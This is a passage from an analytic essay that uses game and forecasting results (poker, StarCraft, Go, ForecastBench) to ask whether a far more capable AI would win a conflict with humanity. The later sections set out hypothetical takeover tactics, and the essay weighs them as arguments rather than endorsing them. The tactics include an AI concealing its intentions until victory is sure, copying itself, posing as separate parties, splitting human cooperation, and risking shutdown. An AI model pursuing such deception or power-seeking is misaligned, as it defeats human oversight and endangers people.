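chance of being ahead ≈ Φ(√n × edge / luck per round)

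Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations: 50% at 0, 84% at 1, 98% at 2 and 99.9% at 3.

Go has no dice, but the players' errors vary from game to game, which adds randomness to the result just as dice would. By the Go section's rough figures, KataGo gains about 0.13 points a move on the top human, or 19 points over 145 moves. The standard deviation over a whole game is about 6.3 points, so KataGo's expected lead is three standard deviations and it should win 99.9% of even games. The 6.3 figure comes from KataGo playing itself, and people are less consistent. If the standard deviation were twice as large, KataGo would win 93%.

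The same formula applies to a series of games. A player with a 55% chance in each game expects to win 55.55 games out of 101, about five more than half. The standard deviation is √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), which is also about five games. The player is therefore one standard deviation ahead and wins the series 84% of the time.

| Chance of winning one game | Best of 11 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
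| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

A rating gap therefore depends on what counts as one game. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game against an opponent is rated 35 Elo points higher. If the organisers rated each best-of-101 series as a single game, the same two players would be about 290 points apart.

These figures assume that each game has its own luck. If the 101 games took place in 11 sessions, and one piece of luck decided all the games in a session, the series would be equivalent to a best of 11, which the better player would win only 63% of the time.

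Playing more games can't help a player who has no edge. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who picks at random with equal probability, every strategy breaks even on average, so greater skill gives no advantage.

### Pluribus at the poker table

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Thirteen professionals, who had each won over $1 million in their careers, took turns filling the other five seats for 10,000 hands. Every player started each hand with $10,000 in chips, and the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, was $100.

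Pluribus's estimated edge was 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or $4.80, which is a very high win rate at this level. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, report a standard error of 88 thousandths for its uncorrected results. Over 10,000 hands, that implies a standard deviation of 8.8 big blinds (88 thousandths × √10,000), or $880, for a single hand. Luck in a single hand, measured by this standard deviation, is therefore about 180 times as large as the edge.

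| Hands | Expected winnings | Typical luck | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,800 | $27,800 | 57% |
| 10,000 | $48,000 | $88,000 | 71% |
| 100,000 | $480,000 | $278,000 | 96% |

The professionals played about 180 hands an hour across four tables, so 1,000 hands takes most of a working day and 100,000 takes more than 550 hours. Pluribus was behind by about $70,000 in chips after its 10,000 hands. If its true edge was $4.80 a hand, a result at least that bad would happen about 9% of the time.

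Brown and Sandholm could still conclude that Pluribus was better because they used AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck. Whenever chance affects a hand, such as when the dealer turns over a card, AIVAT estimates how much that helped or hurt Pluribus and subtracts that amount. It also averages over the other cards Pluribus could have held, since the program had worked out how it would play all of them. Brown and Sandholm say this reduces the variance by a factor of about nine, so 10,000 hands are as informative as roughly 90,000 uncorrected ones.

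The correction left a standard error of 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the edge is uncertain. Allowing for this reduces Pluribus's chance of being ahead after 100,000 hands from 96% to about 90%, but leaves its chance after 1,000 hands at 57%. A second experiment, in which two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, supports the result. They lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

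AIVAT is fair only if the testers set its estimates of luck before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule with the Pluribus data and produced estimates in which every player won more than two big blinds a hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. Kim and Sandholm stress that Brown and Sandholm did not make this mistake.

Without such a correction, even very long matches can be inconclusive. The program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 80,000 hands, a result that *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as on the very edge of statistical significance. For scale, a player who folded every hand in that two-player game would lose 750 thousandths per hand.

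Hidden cards also limit a stronger player's edge, because no amount of skill lets a player see the other players' cards. A player who bets only with the best hands reveals those hands by betting, and opponents fold. Pluribus therefore balances its bets across all the hands it could hold, so it sometimes has to bluff and sometimes has to hold back.

A two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss always has a strategy, called a Nash equilibrium, that can't lose on average if the players take turns in each position. With six players there is no such guarantee, so the only evidence of Pluribus's superiority is its results. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that expert-level poker no longer needs a specialised program like Pluribus, because general language models can play at that level without extra training. Testing one model over 150,000 hands without correcting for luck would cost $10,500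 to $45,000, so the researchers played 5,000 hands and applied a correction.

### StarCraft, Diplomacy and Generals.io

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league, Grandmaster, in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. That left well over a hundred people at its level or above, so AlphaStar was not superhuman.

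DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed so that it could not win just by clicking faster than people. It could make at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds, and it took about 0.11 seconds to act on what it saw. It also had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 0.37 seconds later, and had to move a camera around the map as people do. Earlier StarCraft programs made tens of thousands of actions a minute and still lost to good amateurs.

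AlphaStar was rated 6,275 with Protoss, its strongest of the game's three factions, and 5,835 with Zerg, its weakest. A 440-point lead means a 78% chance of winning under the game's own formula, compared with 93% under Elo.

Earlier versions had at first done even better against professionals. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* recounts that in December 2018 AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who was not playing his usual faction, 5–0, and then beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Those versions could view all visible parts of the map at once. In January 2019 Komincz played a live game against a new version that had to use a camera. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) reports that this version had an estimated rating of over 7,000 and relied on massing a single unit type, the Stalker. Komincz scouted its army, built a large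 force of Immortals, which are strong against Stalkers, and won.

One game is weak evidence about the size of a gap, but a longer series gives the weaker side more time to learn, and the formula for repeated games assumes a constant edge. Brown and Sandholm note that players learned to beat the programs for StarCraft and Dota 2, another video game, as they gained experience against them. They suggest that the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium strategy, so the programs had weaknesses that people could find. AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating doesn't measure this risk, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and its opponents could not study it.

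The board game Diplomacy adds negotiation. Its seven players each control a European power and make private agreements, which they can break. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and its average share of the points was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An average player would get a seventh, or 14.3%. Even a player who scores twice as much as the others takes only about a quarter of the points, partly because the others can combine against whoever is ahead.

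The clearest recent success is in Generals.io, an online game in which players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture the enemy's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that came first in all ten weekly rankings during its test. The paper also recalculates the ratings in six ways, using 173,776 games among 14,616 players. The program came first each time, with over 95% confidence in five. This is stronger evidence than AlphaStar's because it covers far more games and ranks the program above every human on the ladder.

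General-purpose models are still much weaker than AlphaStar at StarCraft II. In *JEV-Star* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 planned the strategy and a separate controller carried it out. They won both games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, which is consistent with any win rate above about 22%. In 2019, a version of AlphaStar that had only learned to imitate human games already beat the built-in Elite bot 96% of the time in one type of match.

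### Forecasting

Forecasting real events has no opponent, but chance limits how well anyone can do. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is q, then

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

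Even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid the first term. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average. A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. On a single question, the forecaster who says 60% beats the perfect one whenever the event does not happen, which is 30% of the time. Over 100 such questions, the perfect forecaster has the better score about 86% of the time.

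ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects its early results, published in 2024:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best model, shown the crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
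| Best model, without the crowd's forecast | 0.136 |

Models soon overtook the public, whose median forecast fell from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Early in 2026, superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017, or about a year of progress at the rate given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

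The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above them on questions generated from databases.

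Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, under severe time pressure, while AI systems are answering different ones. The benchmark therefore has to adjust for difficulty, and the Institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. A superforecaster quoted in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Chance could explain one system passing that score, but it is a less convincing explanation for 17 systems doing so.

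The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first problem by giving its professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions. A team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest lead is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus tournament open to everyone, a bot was in first place in August and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

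Top humans and the best AI systems are therefore about equal on questions of this kind, but these contests could not show a large difference in ability even if there were one. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that the superforecasters' score, adjusted for difficulty, was 0.081 in October 2025. If their probabilities are typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the second term of the formula is 0.01, and a perfect forecaster with the same information would score 0.071. If they are typically wrong by 20 points, that forecaster would score 0.041. In these two cases, superforecasters could improve by only 0.01 to 0.04, much less than the 0.169 by which they already beat someone who always says 50%.

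Forecasters have just as little room to improve on a good prediction market. *Foresight Arena* puts the possible gain over a well-calibrated market at 0.01 to 0.03. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. They chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Their returns on imaginary $100 bets ranged from −18% to +10%. With 104 even-money bets, luck alone typically moves the return by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so these returns are weak evidence of which model was the best bettor.

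The best possible score depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who learned that a team's goalkeeper was injured would be estimating a different chance, and could beat a perfect forecaster who didn't know. An AI system much better than people at finding such facts could gain more than 0.01 to 0.04, though nobody knows how many useful facts can be found before an event.

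## Whether a large capability gap would decide an open-ended conflict

Poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy have fixed rules, and every player knows a game is under way. In a struggle for power, the parties can bring in allies, invent weapons or refuse to fight, and one of them may not know the struggle has begun.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other assets that would let its holder dominate the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that how large a lead is needed depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also take much more than the power to destroy, because the winner might have to withstand every later attack. An AI could therefore cause a catastrophe without such an advantage,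 for example by starting a war that destroyed both its enemies and the computers it ran on.

### The argument from games

People who play Stockfish can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish, but they can predict that they will lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that people should expect to lose a conflict with a far more capable AI even if nobody can say how it would win. On this view, people could prepare for any plan they can think of, so a better strategist would choose a different one.

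For Stockfish, the prediction has thousands of games behind it. Nobody has fought a superhuman AI, so the argument needs some premises in place of those games:

- Conflict rewards the kind of skill that AI systems have.
- An AI's lead in that skill is large outside games too.
- Skill can make up for starting with far fewer resources.
- The weaker side has no safe result to play for, such as a draw in chess.

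### Whether intelligence wins power

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that intelligence matters as much in leadership as it does in chess. Part of their evidence is a set of scores that Swedish men in various occupations got on the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
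|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |

If fast information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of people, about 3 standard deviations above the mean. These averages are evidence against the idea that high test scores alone lead to power. But they describe whom organisations choose as leaders, and don't show how much more a cleverer leader would achieve. An army test also measures few of the social skills leaders use, and an AI might have those skills too.

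Barak and Edelman explain the pattern by the limits of prediction. A sophisticated model forecasts tomorrow's weather better than a simple rule of thumb, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. They expect the same of plans that run for years and depend on many other people. Training an AI to make such plans is also difficult if it learns only from the final result. If, for example, each step had a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a plan of 100 steps would avoid every dead end 37% of the time, and a plan of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries. In chess, a program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do in the real world.

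However, a strong player can win without seeing far ahead. KataGo gains a small fraction of a point on an average move and plans again after every reply. In a political struggle, money, allies and computing power are useful in nearly every possible future, so a party could accumulate them without knowing what will happen. Unpredictability is a greater problem for a plan in which every step depends on the last. One reader of the essay also pointed out that an AI would need only one long-range plan that works.

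When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Companies have since used it to train agents that finish software tasks about a working week long. A program can check the answers to those tasks, so they are weak evidence about plans that take years and face opponents, but AI can clearly learn a wider range of work this way than it could then.

### Forecasting and persuasion

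In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and consider superintelligence, as it is usually described, an incoherent idea. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

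Their reason is that different things keep people from perfection in different activities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan says people are limited in chess by how much they can compute, in writing by the nature of the activity, and in medical research by missing knowledge. More computing helps most in chess, and he argues that most tasks are not like chess.

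The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly. The best AI systems now roughly match top human forecasters, and Wilson reports that professionals held six of the top ten individual places on Metaculus in summer 2026, down from nine the season before. Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that nobody has run a direct contest between AI and superforecasters on the hardest subjects, such as geopolitics and strategic risk, where data are sparse, although most of the questions in Metaculus's contests are geopolitical.

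If AI forecasters keep improving, the next limit is how predictable events are. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes three guesses at how good the best possible forecaster could be, based on past gains in forecasting and on how far chess engines have surpassed people. Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance, and the event then happens. Under the three guesses, the best forecaster would on average have given it a 54%, 56% or 62% chance.

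These gains can mean a much larger increase in how often a forecaster is right. Suppose a forecaster says 64% on half of such questions and 36% on the other half, and events happen at exactly those rates. The average probability it gives to events that happen is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%, and its best guess is right 64% of the time. The same calculation for an average of 62% makes it right about 75% of the time. The market's 50% is no better than a coin toss on these questions. The advantage of being right 64% of the time would be modest if a conflict depended on a single judgment of this kind, but if it depended on 25 separate ones, the forecaster would have about a 93% chance of getting most of them right.

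There is less evidence about persuasion. The reply essay *ai is not normal technology* says both predictions are false or soon will be. Barak and Edelman are sceptical of superhuman persuasion, and compare it to talking a dog out of a bone, where being far more intelligent helps very little. But people, unlike dogs, can follow arguments and accept money. An AI seeking power would also seldom have to persuade people to act against their own interests. It could pay them, or offer one group an advantage over another, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't cover such offers.

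### Playing Stockfish with an extra queen

Even a very large lead in skill might not be enough if the other side has far more resources. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, tested this by playing Stockfish 14, rated 3549, with some of the engine's pieces removed. By the Elo formula, titotal should win about one in 1.3 million games without a handicap. Stockfish played at the highest level on Lichess, with one second a move.

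| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's lead in material | Result | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 8% | Lost every game | – |
| Rook | 15% | One win and one draw in about 50 games | About 2900 |
| Two bishops | 18% | Two wins in four games | 3549 |
| Queen | 30% | Nine wins in ten games | About 3900 |

The last column gives the rating of a player who would get the same score against Stockfish in even games. For the rook, titotal's own estimate is lower, about 2750.

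When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal avoided tactics and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual piece values, the side with a queen starts with 39 points and the side without one starts with 30. Once the knights and bishops are gone, the totals are 27 and 18, so the lead grows from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less than its value suggests because it starts in the corner and usually enters the game late. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

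Chess players and programmers who discussed the experiment objected that Stockfish, like other ordinary engines, is bad at playing from behind. One of them, rated about 2100 on Lichess, beat a later version of Stockfish that started without a rook on the first try, but needed more than 50 very fast games to win one against the Leela bot that plays without its queen. People can also beat weaker opponents from behind. The grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game.

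Leela's later victory at rook odds in Jerusalem confirms that titotal's results greatly understate what a program can do when it anticipates human mistakes. But titotal's method still works against Leela. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, people won five games there by simplifying into winning endgames.

Extra pieces also help little if a player doesn't know how to use them. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth perhaps 50 rating points to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a much better player, even when he started without his queen.

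The experiment counters the claim that no material advantage can save the weaker player. It doesn't show how large an advantage people would need against an AI. titotal acknowledges this, and adds that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. But the world's armed forces together would have far more than a 30% advantage over an AI that depended on people for its electricity. One commenter gave the example of computer strategy games, where experienced players beat the hardest computer opponents even though those opponents often get extra resources that the player doesn't.

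### Small forces against large ones

In an online reading group on Bostrom's book (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one participant cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spanish also benefited from new diseases, took rulers hostage, and gained many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between groups of people, one of which was following its advice.

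That answer makes a united humanity fighting a machine less plausible, but the two conquests were chosen because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. Their superior weapons did not help them against hunger, long distances and hostile local people.

An AI project could instead try to outgrow its rivals. The reading group discussed an estimate that a project with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this was too high, because the project would not have to match the whole economy if it targeted the armed forces or stole what it needed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the project smaller than the world's armed forces. Even a 10,000-fold increase would give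 it only $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of the world's output at the time. He thought others were more likely to seize a rich AI company's property than the company was to rob them without serious consequences.

He made an exception for sudden changes that nobody expects. If AI research quickly became the most valuable resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. The result would then depend on how fast the gap opened and who noticed, which capability scales don't measure.

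### What a rating leaves out

An Elo rating measures how well a player does in a particular game that both sides have agreed to play, alone and on equal terms. In a conflict, either side may refuse to play that game, get help from others, or start with an advantage.

**People would have AI of their own.** Barak and Edelman think the right comparison is between an AI with long-term goals and people who use AI for work they can judge piece by piece, such as writing software. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI, and don't expect the second to dominate. Chess is less encouraging, because teams of a person and an engine used to beat engines, but Barak and Edelman note that major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended as engines improved. A participant in KatjaGrace's group cited a match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky,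 helped by an older engine rated about 3050, lost 3½–½ to Stockfish 5, rated 3290. The gap between the engines alone predicts 3.2 points out of 4 for Stockfish, so Naroditsky's help made no visible difference. Four games can't settle the matter, but they suggest people would depend mainly on how good their AI was and whether it stayed loyal to them.

The outcome would depend partly on who chooses the contest, because AI's lead varies enormously between activities. Engines are at least 800 Elo points ahead of people at chess, while in July 2026 people were about 930 points ahead of the best model on a set of visual puzzles. AI's average lead across the two is close to zero, but whichever side chose between them would almost certainly win. An AI would try to fight over something like computer security, and people would do better to rely on their control of buildings and power stations.

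**Either side can avoid an open conflict.** People can disconnect an AI system if they know they should. Commenters on titotal's experiment argued that a capable AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so its opponents would never get to use their larger resources. But an AI that behaves well to avoid suspicion can't openly gather weapons or money, and each secret step risks discovery.

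**The two sides may differ in thinking speed and in numbers.** Rating lists apply to a stated time limit, but in an open-ended conflict a faster side could act several times before a slower one reacts. An AI could also make copies of itself. A participant in the reading group suggested that copies could pose as separate parties, so that nobody would hold the original responsible for what they did. The same participant thought an AI might break up its opponents' cooperation, as the Italian mafia does when it corrupts part of the police. Humanity's combined resources are of little use if its governments spend them fighting one another. Copies would have to coordinate too, but that should be easier for systems with the same goals and training.

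**The conflict may happen only once.** Shin Jinseo lost his first game against KataGo, changed his approach and won the next two. People who lost control of their governments or weapons might never get another chance. The AI would take a similar risk, because its operators could shut it down after a failed first attempt. Luck would also matter more in a single contest than over a long series of poker hands, where it evens out.

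### Stalemate

A weaker chess player can aim for a draw. The nearest equivalent in war is deterrence, in which a side that can't win makes sure the other would suffer too much damage for victory to be worthwhile.

A participant in the reading group suggested that the United States could have dominated the world just after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. We don't know who was right, because the United States never tried. But its nuclear monopoly, one of the largest military leads in history, did not result in world domination, and it ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

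An AI might be harder to deter than a government. A government would probably not attack if it had an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed. A third participant pointed out that an AI might accept those odds if it valued ruling the world highly enough and had no aversion to risk. Threats also work less well against a system that has hidden copies of itself.

A conflict that neither side wins could still be a disaster for people. In chess the two players always share one point, so one player's loss is the other's gain, but both sides can lose a war. Limits on total victory therefore make a decisive strategic advantage less likely, but they don't make the conflict safe.

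### A worked example

A simple model shows how these considerations interact. Economists use formulas of this kind for contests such as lobbying and war:

odds that the AI wins = 10^(D/400) / r^m

D is the AI's lead in skill in Elo points, r is the ratio of its opponents' resources to its own, and m sets how much resources matter. Doubling the opponents' resources halves the AI's odds of winning if m is 1 and divides them by four if m is 2. The model assumes a single contest without draws.

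Suppose D is 1,000 points, roughly the best chess engines' lead over Magnus Carlsen, r is 100 and m is 1. The skill gap alone would give the AI odds of 316 to 1. Dividing by 100 leaves about 3.2 to 1, a 76% chance of winning. Each row of the table changes one of these assumptions and keeps the rest:

| Assumption changed | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The skill lead is only half as large outside games (D = 500) | 15% |
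| The opponents' own AI reduces the lead to 400 points | 9% |
| Only a tenth of the opponents' resources take part (r = 10) | 97% |
| The AI's resources double four times before anyone notices (r = 6.25) | 98% |
| Resources matter more (m = 2) | 3% |

A 1,000-point gap is therefore compatible with almost any result. The changes can also cancel out. If the AI doubles its resources four times before discovery, but resources matter more, r^m is 6.25², or about 39. The AI's odds are then about 8 to 1, which gives it an 89% chance of winning.

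We can't get the right value of m from chess. To reproduce titotal's nine wins in ten games, m has to be about 62, because a 30% advantage in material must overcome a skill gap worth 1.3 million to one. With the same m, an army that outnumbered an equally skilled one 13 to 10 would be favored to win by about 12 million to one. Outnumbered armies have won far too often for those odds to be right.
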